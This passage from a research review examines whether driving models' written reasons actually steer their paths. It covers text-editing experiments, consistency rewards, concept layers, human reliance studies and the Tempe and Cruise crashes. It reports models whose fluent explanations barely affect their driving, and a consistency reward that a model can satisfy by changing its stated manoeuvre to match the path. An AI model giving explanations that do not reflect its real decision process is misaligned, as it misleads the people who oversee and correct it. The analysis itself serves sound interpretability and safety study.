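These comparisons test only behavioural faithfulness. Policy Y in the earlier merging example would do well on them, even though its estimates hardly affected its actions. To test mechanistic faithfulness, researchers have to change the stated reasons and see whether the driving changes.

Manalu and colleagues edited each model's text and had the model plan again from the same images. Any edit might disturb a network a little, so they also tried a paraphrase with the same meaning and subtracted its effect:

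effect = (shift in the path after the edit) − (shift after a paraphrase)

The table gives the average effect, in metres, for the three models the researchers tested on recordings from NVIDIA's driving dataset. The last column shows how far the path moved when they blanked the cameras.

| Model | Path ended on the stated side | Text deleted | Decision rewritten | Cameras blanked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
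| AutoVLA | 66 of 74 | 0.67 | 0.26 | 2.58 |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 59 of 121 | 0.22 | 0.48 | 3.24 |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 71 of 155 | 0.005 | 0.64 | 3.28 |

AutoVLA resembles policy Y. Its text predicted its direction well, but deleting the text moved the path more than rewriting the decision did, so the model seems to depend more on having some text than on what the text means. A reader could therefore use the text to predict a turn but not to correct one. Alpamayo 1.5's stated direction was a poor predictor of its path, at least as measured by endpoints, but changing the decision did move the path, so editing its text gives an engineer some control.

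The results for Alpamayo 1.5 also show why deleting the text is a weak test of whether the model uses it. Deleting the sentence had almost no effect, but rewriting it shifted the path by 0.64 metres on average and by 2.1 metres at its end. The path generator can presumably rely on the images when there is no sentence, but a wrong sentence conflicts with them.

When Wagner and colleagues removed the reasoning from four models, planning scores changed by less than 0.2 points on a ten-point scale, and three of the four models improved slightly. When they increased the randomness of word choice in the two Alpamayo models until the text was nonsense, the scores fell only moderately. These experiments show that the models hardly need the text to plan well, but not how fluent but wrong text would affect their planning.

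Manalu and colleagues call the link between words and path weak because even the largest effect for Alpamayo 1.5 was only a fifth of the effect of blanking the cameras. That is a harsh standard, since a car without cameras has lost nearly everything it needs. But the effect is also small compared with the change in path that some of the edits implied. Over 6.4 seconds, the length of Alpamayo 1.5's plans, a car moving at 10 metres per second travels 64 metres if it holds its speed and 32 if it brakes evenly to a stop. If the words controlled the path, changing "stop" to "proceed" should move the end of the path by tens of metres.

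Other evidence is consistent with a partial link between reasoning and driving that varies between models. Yu and colleagues cite VLADriveBench, a set of simulator tests in which Alpamayo 1.5's reasoning influenced its actions and ORION's did not. In *CausalDriveBench*, Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026) replaced Alpamayo 1.5's reasoning with contradictory texts and saw no change in the path, but they did this in only one scene.

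The main experiment tested 13 models on 7,285 questions about causes, such as whether the car would still have gone if the light had been red. Accuracy on these questions correlated only weakly (−0.1) with error in the planned paths. With 13 models, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.5, so this does not establish that the two abilities are unrelated. Some individual models clearly did better on one than the other. The model with the most accurate paths, for example, came seventh on the questions.

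Manalu and colleagues also digitally removed from the images an object that a model had named as its reason. The new texts never mentioned the removed object as present, which suggests that the models based these parts of their texts on the images. But the new path did not always match the newly stated manoeuvre. In one example, Alpamayo 1.5's text changed from moving right around a stopped truck to moving left, while the path stayed about the same.

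### Training for consistency

*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* examined whether training that improves a model's driving also improves the reasons it gives. One person compared 200 pairs of texts from Alpamayo models before and after reinforcement learning. After training, the model often planned better paths even when its text was unchanged or worse. This makes sense if training rewards the path and doesn't constrain the text.

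The researchers then tried to train for faithfulness. Their definition of mechanistic faithfulness is strict. If somebody overwrites "keep lane" with "turn right", the path must turn right, with no other route by which the images could restore the original plan. Rewarding this directly would take too many interventions, so they used a behavioural substitute with five checks. Each check gives R = 1 if two items are consistent and 0 if they are not:

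1. the scene and its description
2. the description and the justification for a manoeuvre
3. the justification and the named manoeuvre
4. the named manoeuvre and the path
5. the justification and the path

The overall score is the product R₁ × R₂ × R₃ × R₄ × R₅, so a single inconsistency reduces it to zero. If the checks were perfect, a mechanistically faithful model would always pass. Passing doesn't prove that a model is faithful, though, because it could compute its path separately from its text and still produce text that matches.

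A smaller network learned to carry out the checks, and its outputs became part of the reward. The table shows the results for a model trained on driving in the United States and tested on about 20,000 German scenes.

| Reward used in training | Average path error | Passed all five checks |
|---|---|---|
| None (before reinforcement learning) | 6.12 m | 27.7% |
| Accurate paths | 4.17 m | 43.4% |
| Reasoning similar to an expert's | 4.28 m | 57.5% |
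| Accurate paths and consistency | 4.32 m | 61.4% |

Training for consistency raised the pass rate by 18 percentage points compared with training for accuracy alone, but more than a third of the outputs still failed at least one check. It also increased the path error slightly, by about 4 per cent. Gemini, a language model, both supplied the verdicts for training the small network and graded the final results. It agreed with the majority of human reviewers on 87 to 95 per cent of verdicts, depending on the check, but the driving model may have learned some of Gemini's biases.

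The researchers expected faithful reasoning to help most with rare dangers. They inserted hazards such as fires and falling cyclists into 66 scenes and checked whether each model responded properly in both its text and its path. Neither model did well. The consistent model succeeded in 7.6 per cent of scenes (about five) and Alpamayo 1.5 in 4.6 per cent (about three). The researchers describe this as a 1.6-fold improvement, but a difference of about two scenes could easily be chance.

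*DriveMA* uses a simpler form of the same idea. It converts each generated path back into a named manoeuvre and rewards the model if this matches the one the model stated. Because the set of manoeuvres is small, a program can check the match without a language model as judge. But this too rewards agreement, which the model can achieve by changing its stated manoeuvre to fit the path.

### What does a driving network rely on when it writes nothing?

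*Driving the Wrong Way* looked for concepts inside two driving models that write no reasons. Each model scores many candidate paths and chooses the best. The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that approximates the activity x inside the model as a combination of features:

x ≈ Dz

Each column of D is one feature, and z records how active each feature is. Their version allowed at most 64 of 256 features to be active at once. They named the features by looking at the scenes that activated them most, then measured how the model's scores changed when they set a feature to its average value.

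Changing a feature that represented a car close ahead changed the model's score for obeying traffic lights. This effect is causal inside the network, but on the road a car ahead does not cause a red light. The two often occur together because cars queue at junctions, and the model had learned that correlation. A written reason might well have hidden this, because "Slow down for the red light" sounds right even if the network is reacting to the car in front.

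When the researchers switched off three features that seemed to do harm, the overall driving score rose from 0.50 to 0.59, compared with 0.52 for the unmodified model without the autoencoder. The modified model stayed on the road more often and made less progress, so it was driving more cautiously. The experiment does not test the traffic-light correlation, because the traffic-light score was almost perfect before and after. To show that these three features were at fault, the researchers would also need to switch off other influential features and see whether caution alone gives a similar gain.

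They also found that removing the rear camera from one of the models left its features unchanged. Car A could hardly merge safely with such a model, since car B approaches from behind. A written explanation that described the gap behind car A would not have revealed the problem, because it could be fluent and even correct by luck.

### Vehicles that announce what they will do

Some researchers want vehicles to send their reasons to each other. Gao, Wu and colleagues argue in *Automated Vehicles Should be Connected with Natural Language* (2025) that messages in ordinary language take little bandwidth and work between cars with different software. *LangCoop* (2025) makes language the main medium between vehicles, partly so that people can understand and verify the messages. *SafeCoop* (2025) lists transparency among the benefits found in earlier work.

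The agents in *CoopReflect* (2025) come closest to a learned team. They are language models that talk while they drive, a task the paper calls the talking vehicles problem. After each episode they discuss how to cooperate better, and they revise both their messages and driving through trial and error. In another system, CoLMDriver, vehicles negotiate in language before they act.

The evidence for such systems mostly concerns how well the cars drive. Tang and colleagues report a driving score of 88.53 for CoLMDriver across interactive scenarios in a simulator. A high score does not show that the cars did what they announced, or that the messages affected how they drove. Lowe and colleagues showed with simpler agents that messages can predict the sender's actions while the receiver ignores them.

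Researchers could measure how often a sender carries out the manoeuvre it announced. They could also replace a message with one from another scene to see whether the receiver drives differently. The first measurement should not treat every broken announcement as a fault. If A announces that it will wait and B then stops, A may be right to go.

A false message could do more harm than a false log entry, because another car may act on it. If car B announces that it will yield but then holds its speed, car A may already have moved into the gap. In Yu and colleagues' reliable pairs, Alpamayo 1.5 carried out its stated manoeuvre 74 per cent of the time. As a rough illustration, if two cars each carried out their announced manoeuvres at that rate, independently of each other, both would do so in 55 per cent of exchanges (0.74²). Cars that communicate might do better, especially if training penalised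 broken announcements, but someone would have to measure this.

### Giving the words a fixed effect

Designers can decide in advance what effect a network's text has, instead of relying on the network to learn to use it. Jain, Mahindrakar and colleagues (2026) did this in *Seeing Is Not Steering* without changing the planner. The planner proposes 32 paths, and a separate language model lists facts about the scene, including the colour of the traffic light, the positions of other road users and the free distance ahead. A program then rejects any path that conflicts with these facts, such as one that crosses the stop line at a red light.

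Rejecting paths could help even if the facts were useless, because it makes the car choose differently in difficult scenes. The researchers therefore added a control that switched to the next-best path in the same scenes without using the facts. The table shows gains on a difficult benchmark, with 95 per cent intervals in brackets. The planner alone scored 41.2 out of 100.

| Source of the facts | Gain over no check | Gain over the control |
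|---|---|---|
| Language model | 2.4 (0.1 to 4.7) | 2.0 (−0.1 to 4.2) |
| Maps and annotations | 4.4 (2.4 to 6.4) | 3.6 (1.7 to 5.6) |

Exact facts clearly helped. The language model's facts may have helped too, but the evidence is inconclusive. They were often wrong where it mattered, and the model missed about a third of red lights in real images. The check changed the path in 1,221 scenes, but the simulator confirmed in only 40 per cent of them that the rejected path would have caused the stated problem. The stated reason was certainly why the program changed the path each time, but it was often a bad reason.

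Jain and colleagues also gave the same facts to two learned components as ordinary inputs. Removing the facts changed one component's choice in more than a third of scenes, so it was using them, but neither component drove better with them. The researchers describe both as weak designs, and a better one might benefit from the facts.

Wagner and colleagues went further and computed the whole path from the text. A program extracted the stated steering and acceleration, and a simple model of a car's motion turned these into positions. The images can therefore affect the path only through the stated actions. Scores run from 0 for a crash to 10 for driving like an expert, and a reasonable path that ignores the instruction scores 4.

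| Model | Its own path | Path computed from its text |
|---|---|---|
| Molmo2-ER | 2.15 | 3.49 |
| AutoVLA | 3.13 | 3.90 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.57 | 3.89 |
| Cosmos-Reason2 | 3.65 | 4.01 |
| OneVL | 3.91 | 4.42 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 4.05 | 4.10 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 4.18 | 4.31 |
| Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 | 4.40 | 4.55 |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 4.69 | 4.30 |
| Alpamayo 2 | 5.06 | 4.69 |

Eight of the ten models improved. Wagner and colleagues conclude that these models reason adequately about what to do but fail to turn that reasoning into a path. Part of the gain may instead come from the motion model, because the weakest models sometimes output paths that no car could follow, and a motion model would replace these with smooth ones whatever the text contained. Researchers could settle this with a control like the one Jain and colleagues used, by computing paths from actions stated in other scenes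 and measuring how much of the improvement remains.

The two best planners did worse with the remedy. This may be partly because the decisions in the text were bad and partly because the vocabulary is limited, since "decelerate" does not specify how hard to brake. But higher scores are possible with the same vocabulary. When the researchers put a human driver's actions through the same motion model, the score was 5.93, higher than any model achieved either way. Wagner and colleagues also scored each path without simulating how other road users would respond, and those responses matter a great deal in a merge.

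Making a car always carry out its stated action also removes a possible safeguard. In Yu and colleagues' sample, 7 of 150 texts proposed an unsafe manoeuvre. The car would carry out every such manoeuvre unless another system stopped it, whereas a model whose path depends only loosely on its text might avoid some of them.

The remedy also makes only part of the text faithful. Suppose car A writes "B is yielding, so accelerate". The program extracts "accelerate" and ignores the rest, so changing "yielding" to "braking for a queue" would not change the path. Designers could give the reason an effect as well by adding a rule, like those of Jain and colleagues, that rejects every path into the gap unless the car has stated that B is yielding. Correcting that statement would then change what car A may do, but the rule would be only as reliable as the model's judgment of whether B is yielding.

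## Do readable concepts help people judge when to rely on a system?

Suppose a display in car A shows "B will yield: 90%", but car B is not going to yield. A safety driver who reads the display might notice the error and brake. Researchers who study whether people do this measure four different outcomes.

| Outcome | What a researcher would record |
|---|---|
| Liking | How highly the driver rates the display |
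| Reported trust | How far the driver says they trust the car |
| Prediction | Whether the driver can say what the car will do next |
| Override | Whether the driver stops the bad merges and leaves the good ones alone |

Only prediction and override bear on appropriate reliance. A driver who likes the display and trusts the car may still fail to stop a bad merge. Predicting that car A is about to accelerate helps the driver decide whether to stop it, but the driver must also recognise that accelerating would be a mistake. Feng (2026), in *Human-Aware Agentic Driving*, similarly distinguishes reported trust, intention to delegate, actual use and understanding of a system's limits. Being ready to take the wheel is distinct from all of these, since a driver can distrust a car and still be unable to take over.

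### A real car that displayed its concepts

In *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars*, Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues (2024) put a concept display in a real car. The car was a single learned vehicle, not part of a jointly trained team. Its planner proposed 146 paths, scored each one and followed the best. The researchers replaced the layer that computed the scores with a concept classifier and a new scoring layer. They trained only these two parts, to match concept labels and to choose the same paths as the original planner. The scores then depended only on the values of concepts such as "approaching stopped vehicle". In simulation, the car drove almost exactly as before.

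An experienced safety driver tested the car on private ground with the concepts on a screen as percentages. The researchers describe three events:

1. The car kept stopping just before a pick-up zone, and the driver blamed the zone. The display showed "close to another vehicle". When the driver moved the car away from some parked vehicles, it drove on.
2. The car stopped beside a traffic cone, and the driver blamed the cone. "Approaching stopped vehicle" had peaked just beforehand, although no vehicle was there. The team removed the cone and the car stopped in the same place.
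3. The car stopped safely for a cyclist in every test, but "close to cyclist" stayed below 1 per cent. The driver began to switch on self-driving at lower speeds. The researchers later found that the planner had chosen paths that would have hit the cyclist, and that a separate rule-based system had stopped the car.

In the cyclist tests, a person read a concept and changed how they used the car, and the planner's fault was real. But nobody ran the same tests without the display, and a driver might become more careful around a cyclist even without it. In the pick-up zone test, the classifier ran alongside the original planner and didn't affect its choices, so it was a probe rather than a concept layer.

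The concept values were also inaccurate. On average, when the classifier reported a concept, it was present only 23 per cent of the time, and for cyclists the figure rounded to zero. Kenny and colleagues argue that poor readings are still informative because they show what the planner fails to recognise. That was true of cyclists, for which the planner lacked suitable inputs. However, the new scoring layer matched the original planner's choice about 95 per cent of the time, using ten concepts or fewer. Such close agreement would be unlikely if the values carried only the information their labels describe, so they probably carried other information too, a problem known as leakage. If so, a low value for "close to cyclist" would not prove that the planner had ignored the cyclist.

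Kenny and colleagues followed the road tests with an online study of 120 people, who watched videos of the three events. Half also saw the car's concept explanation, while the others read only that the car had learned from human experts. On a scale of 1 to 7, participants rated how much they agreed with the driver's initial, mistaken belief. The average was 3.37 with the concept explanation and 5.46 without it. These averages were about one and a half standard deviations apart (Cohen's d = 1.58), above the conventional threshold of 0.8 for a large effect.

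This is strong evidence that the explanations changed people's beliefs, but it doesn't show that people could tell a good explanation from a bad one. The study included a fourth event, in which the car braked and the display again suggested a stopped vehicle. The researchers dropped this event after finding that the real cause was a fault in the part that proposes paths. Participants who saw the explanation had moved away from the driver's belief in that case too, even though the explanation was wrong about the cause. The researchers also didn't ask anyone in the online study to predict the car's next move or decide when to take over.

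### What can a preference show?

In *UniDrive*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2026) measured drivers' preferences, which are a less direct measure of reliance. The UniDrive model processes driving video, describes the main danger and marks it on the image. The researchers showed 25 licensed drivers 30 difficult scenes, each with one description from UniDrive and one from an older model. The drivers chose UniDrive's description as more useful in 74.7 per cent of comparisons, as more accurate in 76.8 per cent, and as the one they would trust more in their own car in 82.0 per cent.

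A designer can learn from such preferences which of two descriptions people find clearer. The preferences are also some evidence of accuracy, because the participants could compare the words with the scene. But UniDrive did not drive a car in this study, so the participants had no behaviour to predict and nothing to override. They may have been right to prefer its descriptions even if those descriptions were not reliable enough to act on. The researchers report one failure in which a pedestrian was in the car's lane, but UniDrive described a parked vehicle and advised the driver to "move slightly and pass".

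*Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems* (2023) measured liking and trust for explanations of a car's interactions with other traffic. Its method, CEMA, simulates 100 variations of a scene to identify what caused a manoeuvre, then answers questions such as "Why will you change lanes?" The car used a conventional planner, not a learned team policy. In a survey of 200 people, participants rated CEMA's explanations at least as highly as the best ones written by other people. Those who answered a trust questionnaire after seeing explanations gave slightly higher ratings, by 0.11 points, than those who answered it before. The study can't show whether the higher trust was justified, because it didn't measure how well the car drove.

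### Predicting what a team will do

Two studies of multi-agent reinforcement learning measured how well people could predict what the agents would do. In *Toward Policy Explanations for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022), 116 people answered questions about a team of search-and-rescue robots, such as when a drone would rescue a victim. The new explanations kept only the relevant conditions and included the need for robots to cooperate. Participants averaged 5.2 correct answers out of 6 with these explanations and 2.3 with explanations adapted from an earlier single-agent method (d = 2.0).

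*Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* extended this to robots that each act on their own observations. Such a team's records don't always show which of two tasks came first, so the explanations distinguish what must happen from what may happen. In one experiment, 20 people answered an average of 4.25 of 6 questions correctly with a summary of the whole team's plan, and 3.1 with separate summaries for each robot (d = 0.96). In another, 21 people predicted behaviour from answers to "when", "why not" and "what" questions, with effect sizes between 2.16 and 2.96. These effect sizes look larger than they would in the 2022 study because they appear to be calculated using the spread in people's improvement rather than the spread in their scores.

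These are large gains on the right kind of outcome. But both studies compared a good explanation with a poor one, and neither included a group with no explanation. The poorer versions left out information about cooperation that participants needed to answer the questions, and may have misled them. Participants could also take their time. Neither method draws its explanations from a concept layer, so the studies show that people can learn to predict a team but don't test whether concept layers would help them do so.

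The results also show that reported trust is a poor substitute for prediction. When participants compared summaries of the team's plan, the better summaries improved their answers in both studies but made no significant difference to their trust ratings. The question-by-question explanations improved participants' answers and also raised their trust ratings.

### Easier to predict, harder to correct

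People can also be good at predicting a model's output without being good at catching its mistakes. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. Some participants saw the model's formula and others saw only its output. The formula used either two features or eight. For the apartments used to compare the groups, the model's predictions were the same in every version, so any difference in behaviour came from the presentation.

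People who saw the two-feature formula were the best at guessing what the model would predict. They were no more likely to follow its predictions on ordinary apartments, where following it would have helped them. The last apartment in the test had one bedroom and three bathrooms, and the model's estimate was far too high because it added $350,000 for each bathroom. People who could see the formula corrected this estimate less than those who couldn't. The result held when the researchers repeated the experiment with prices typical of the United States.

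The researchers suspected that the formula gave people too much to look at, so they overlooked the odd combination of rooms. In the final experiment, they added a note pointing out unusual apartments, and the disadvantage essentially disappeared. In an experiment where people made their own estimate before seeing the model, those who could see the formula also corrected mistakes better.

These remedies are harder to apply in a merge, because a safety driver has no time to make a separate judgement first, and a warning about unusual scenes needs software that can recognise them. The study's task was very different from driving, and the participants had no training in spotting the model's errors. Still, a safety driver who watches the concept display instead of the road could easily miss something for the same reason.

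Other research on explanations gives mixed results. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) concludes from earlier experiments that common aids, such as confidence scores and feature-based explanations, do not reliably help people match their reliance to a system's ability, and can even make them rely on it too much. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) argues that people decide whether checking an explanation is worth the effort. In experiments where people and a simulated AI looked for the exit of a maze, the researchers varied the effort and benefits of checking and found that explanations reduced overreliance in some situations. A safety driver has much to gain from checking, but checking also takes attention away from the road.

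### What happens when the explanation is wrong?

Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues (2024), in *What Did My Car Say?*, tested the effect of wrong explanations by showing 232 people short videos of a simulated automated car that always drove well. Each participant saw the same scene with the same driving three times, once with a correct explanation, once with a wrong reason, and once with both the action and the reason wrong. In a scene where the car braked for a pedestrian, the wrong reason was that a cyclist was crossing, and the explanation with both wrong was that the car was merging right.

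| Average result | Correct | Wrong reason | Wrong action and reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with the explanation (0–10) | 6.4 | 3.1 | 2.2 |
| Comfort in relying on the car (0–10) | 4.6 | 3.5 | 2.7 |
| Confidence in its driving (0–10) | 5.2 | 3.7 | 2.8 |
| Would rely on the car rather than take control | 37% | 24% | 16% |

People therefore thought less of the driving because of errors in the car's explanations. This may be reasonable, though Kaufman and colleagues call it surprising, because a car that mistakes a pedestrian for a cyclist could make a more serious mistake next. But that inference depends on the explanations reflecting how the car decides what to do. If they have little effect on the driving, an error in them is weak evidence about the car, and a driver who takes over because of it may interrupt a good manoeuvre. Yu and colleagues found that a third of one driving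 model's texts failed basic checks, so such errors would not be rare.

The participants knew which explanations were wrong because they could see the road clearly and watch each scene three times. Their average age was under 24, and they said what they would do but had no car to take over. Drivers who hear a single explanation in real traffic might not notice the error, in which case it would not lower their trust.

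### When people correct the concepts

In the robot tag trials, an algorithm that knew the true values corrected every wrong concept. Bogani and colleagues had people make the corrections in two studies. In one, 363 participants sorted emails into legitimate and fraudulent, and in the other, 342 sorted photographs of two species of sparrow. The model was right on 80 per cent of the items, and its bottleneck had only six concepts to keep the task manageable. The table shows how many items participants classified correctly.

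| Help from the model | Emails | Sparrows |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Its answer | 81% | 79% |
| Its answer and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| The same, with concepts that people could change | 83% | 83% |

Most of the benefit came from seeing the model's answer. Across all items, neither version with concepts was significantly better than the answer alone. Concepts did help in one case that matters for reliance, when the model misclassified an email. People who saw its concepts were then right 68 per cent of the time, compared with 55 per cent for those who saw only its answer.

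Letting people change the concepts added little, partly because more than a third of them never did. In the sparrow study, those who did were right 86 per cent of the time, significantly more often than people who saw only the model's answer. They may have been more careful to begin with, though looking only at people who changed concepts made no difference in the email study.

Participants changed 33 per cent of the wrong concept values for sparrows and 22 per cent for emails. They also changed 5 and 9 per cent of the correct ones. Let e be the share of values that are wrong. If every change stands, people improve the list of concepts only if they fix more values than they spoil:

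sparrows: 0.33e > 0.05(1 − e), so e must be above 13 per cent

emails: 0.22e > 0.09(1 − e), so e must be above 29 per cent

This is a rough guide, because some participants were probably experimenting to see how the answer changed. But it means people can easily do harm when they correct a model whose concepts are already accurate. Trained supervisors should do better, though they would have less time than these participants.

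Expertise did not clearly solve the problem in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2025). Twelve doctors with expertise in dermatology each diagnosed ten skin images with help from a model that estimated 22 concepts. Seven of them made 93 changes to the concepts, but only 14 altered the model's diagnosis. The doctors who made changes were right 78.6 per cent of the time, compared with 78.0 per cent for those who made none. With so few doctors, the study could have missed a moderate benefit.

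In a second study, 104 people played blackjack with advice from a model. Seeing the model's concepts improved their play. Changing the concepts made players agree with the model more often but did not significantly improve their play. Furby and colleagues warn that some of this extra agreement was misplaced trust.

The researchers are more optimistic about the doctors. On images where doctors changed a concept, they agreed with the model's first diagnosis 66 per cent of the time, close to its accuracy of 70 per cent, which the researchers take as a sign of well-calibrated trust. But similar percentages don't show that the doctors agreed with the model in the right cases. Suppose a model is right in 70 of 100 cases with two possible diagnoses, and a doctor agrees with it in 70. The doctor gets every case right if those are the 70 the model got right, but only 40 right if they include all 30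 of its mistakes. The doctors may also have changed concepts mainly on images where they already doubted the model.

### Five vehicles with ten concepts each

All these participants dealt with one model and had time to think. Suppose one person supervises five automated vehicles, each with ten concepts that update ten times a second. That rate is realistic, since UniDrive processes 9.8 frames a second on a single data-centre chip. Suppose also that the supervisor can read one value and compare it with the road in one second, which is probably generous.

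| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Values on the screen | 5 × 10 | 50 |
| New values each second | 50 × 10 | 500 |
| Time to check every value once | 50 × 1 second | 50 seconds |
| Share checked during a three-second merge | 3 ÷ 50 | 6% |
| Pairs of vehicles whose plans could clash | 5 × 4 ÷ 2 | 10 |

Most values will not change with every update, but even if each concept changes only once every ten seconds, the supervisor faces five changes a second and can check only one. The supervisor also has to check the ten pairs, because two cars can each read the other correctly and still block each other.

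A program could flag suspicious values so that the supervisor need not read them all. Suppose 1 per cent of values are wrong, and the program flags 90 per cent of the wrong ones and 5 per cent of the correct ones. On an average screen,

real alarms = 50 × 0.01 × 0.90 = 0.45

false alarms = 50 × 0.99 × 0.05 ≈ 2.5

Only about 15 per cent of the flags would point to a real error. For half of the flags to point to real errors, the program could flag at most about 0.9 per cent of the correct values. Without any flags, a supervisor who changed values at the rates in the sparrow study would do even worse, fixing about 17 wrong values and making about 248 correct ones wrong over 100 such screens.

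Showing fewer concepts is more promising. If the display showed only "B will yield" and "the gap is long enough" for the one car about to merge, the supervisor could check both in two seconds, leaving one second of a three-second merge to decide and act. But the software would have to choose the right car and concepts, and the supervisor would not see what it left out. The car could instead prompt the supervisor with a question, but Feng points out that this is worthwhile only if the answer improves the driving decision more than the lost time and attention worsen it.

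Time matters much less when people review recordings. The five vehicles produce 30,000 concept values per minute of driving. That is too many to read, but an engineer can search them for every merge in which "B will yield" was high and B did not yield. The engineer can then replay those merges with different concept values, much as Kenny's team removed the traffic cone and reran the test.

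## What evidence do safety engineers and regulators rely on?

After engineers find a bad merge in car A's recordings and repair the policy, somebody still has to decide whether the car is safe enough for public roads. Safety engineers usually base that decision on a safety case, which consists of a claim about how safe the system is in stated conditions, evidence such as test results, and an argument that connects the two. UL 4600, a voluntary standard for autonomous products that appeared in 2020, sets out what a safety case should cover.

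Engineers might claim that car A causes a collision in fewer than one merge in a million. If n test merges pass without a collision, the 95 per cent upper confidence limit on the collision rate is about 3/n, so engineers would need about three million collision-free merges to support the claim.

A concept layer might reduce this number. Suppose car A can cause a collision only if its "B will yield" estimate is badly wrong and a separate check on the gap also fails. If each happens at most once in 1,000 merges, and the two are independent, the combined rate is at most

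1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/1,000,000

Engineers could then test each part separately, with about 3,000 failure-free trials for each. But the argument works only if those are the only ways to crash, the car acts on the estimate and not on information that bypasses it, and the failures are independent. If the estimate and the check both rely on the same wrong position for car B, they will fail together, and the true rate could be close to one in 1,000.

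Readable concepts could enter a safety case in three places, and engineers would have to prove something different in each.

| Use | Example | What engineers must show |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement | Enter a tight gap only if B will yield | The estimate is accurate on the road, and the policy follows it |
| Run-time check | A separate program blocks a merge into a short gap | The measured gap is accurate, and the check does not fail whenever the policy does |
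| Incident diagnosis | "B will yield" stood at 0.9 before a crash | The estimate affected the action |

A run-time check acts directly on the concepts, so it can work even if the policy ignores them. Concepts that were wrong can still help diagnose a failure, as long as the policy used them. Investigators of two well-documented crashes had readable records, but each crash involved a single automated vehicle whose designers had built in states such as an object's class and predicted path. Neither crash is therefore a test of concept layers in a jointly trained team.

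### Tempe, 2018

In March 2018, a test vehicle operated by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, at night and away from any crosswalk. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed what the software had recorded.

| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
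| 5.6 | vehicle | none |
| 5.2 | other | stationary |
| 4.2 | vehicle | stationary |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | alternates between vehicle and other | alternates between the two |
| 2.6 | bicycle | stationary |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the next lane |
| 1.5 | other | stationary, partly in the car's way |
| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane |

The software predicted an object's path from its class and past positions, but it discarded those positions whenever the class changed. It treated objects of class "other" as stationary and usually predicted that vehicles and bicycles would follow their lane. The woman was crossing the road the whole time, but the software predicted that she would stand still or travel along the next lane.

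These labels were wrong, but they affected the car's behaviour. A more faithful readable stage would not have helped, because the fault was in how the next stage responded when a label changed. This fault was easy to find from the record, and Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history after relabelling it.

The error also came 2.6 seconds before impact, when a correct prediction could still have given the car enough time to stop. The software normally limited deceleration to 7 metres per second squared and its rate of increase to 5 metres per second cubed. Under those limits, a car travelling at about 20 metres per second needs roughly 42 metres to stop, a distance it covers in 2.1 seconds without braking. When the software did predict a collision, with 1.2 seconds left, it delayed braking for another second. Uber had added this delay to prevent violent manoeuvres after false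 alarms, and the operator received no alert when it began.

Uber relied on the operator to handle such emergencies, but she was looking down towards her phone until about a second before impact. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and poor supervision of operators as contributing factors. Nobody could read the changing labels as the car approached. A program could have treated repeated relabelling as a warning and slowed the car, though it would also have slowed for some harmless objects.

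### San Francisco, 2023

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise. The Cruise car hit her and stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. Cruise (2024) released an investigation by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, with a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent.

After a collision, Cruise's software was programmed to keep the car in place or pull it over, depending partly on which side had been hit. It inferred the side from the other object's tracked position just before impact. The lidar sensors detected only the pedestrian's raised leg, so this position was wrong, and the software recorded a side impact and directed the car to pull over. The car was already in the outermost lane and did not need to move, but its map mislabelled the edge of that lane.

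The record also shows that the software repeatedly lost and regained the label "pedestrian". Exponent concluded that this did not contribute to the dragging, because the collision software treated every object that was not a vehicle in the same way as a pedestrian. Correcting the position could have kept the car still, so an investigator who blamed the label changes, as the Tempe crash might suggest, would have fixed the wrong fault.

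The software also had no concept of a collision between two other road users. Almost five seconds before the Cruise car hit the pedestrian, its predicted paths for her and the Nissan were consistent with a collision between them. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, argues that these predictions should have been a warning of danger.

It is less clear whether the car could have avoided her. Exponent concludes in its summary that it might not have, even if the software had reacted to the first collision. Koopman, using figures from the same analysis, writes that braking as soon as she entered the lane would have prevented contact. She was then 6.6 metres ahead, and the car was travelling at 8.2 metres per second. Stopping in that distance requires a deceleration of 5.2 metres per second squared if braking is instant, but 8.3 after a delay of 0.3 seconds, which is close to the limit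 on a dry road. Slowing down earlier would have given the car a better margin.

A person watching the readable states could not have prevented the dragging, because the car started moving again about 0.05 seconds after it stopped. Remote staff connected within five seconds of the impact, when the car was already pulling over. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) suggests that the car should have waited for remote confirmation before moving. That rule would have worked even if nobody knew why the software made the car pull over.

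Readable records help regulators only if companies share them. More than 100 Cruise employees knew that one of its driverless cars had dragged a pedestrian before the company met officials the next day. Cruise did not mention the dragging in its first meetings with state and federal regulators. It relied on a video to show it, but connection problems may have prevented officials from seeing the video properly. Quinn Emanuel, the law firm Cruise hired to investigate, found no proof that the company intended to mislead regulators. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permit three weeks after the crash.

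In Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), the company recalled the collision software in 950 vehicles and stated that an updated version would have kept the car still. It estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could occur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Before the crash, Cruise had driven about five million miles without injuring a pedestrian. At the estimated rates, the chance of meeting the fault at least once in that distance was between

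1 − e^(−5/100) ≈ 5 per cent and 1 − e^(−5/10) ≈ 39 per cent
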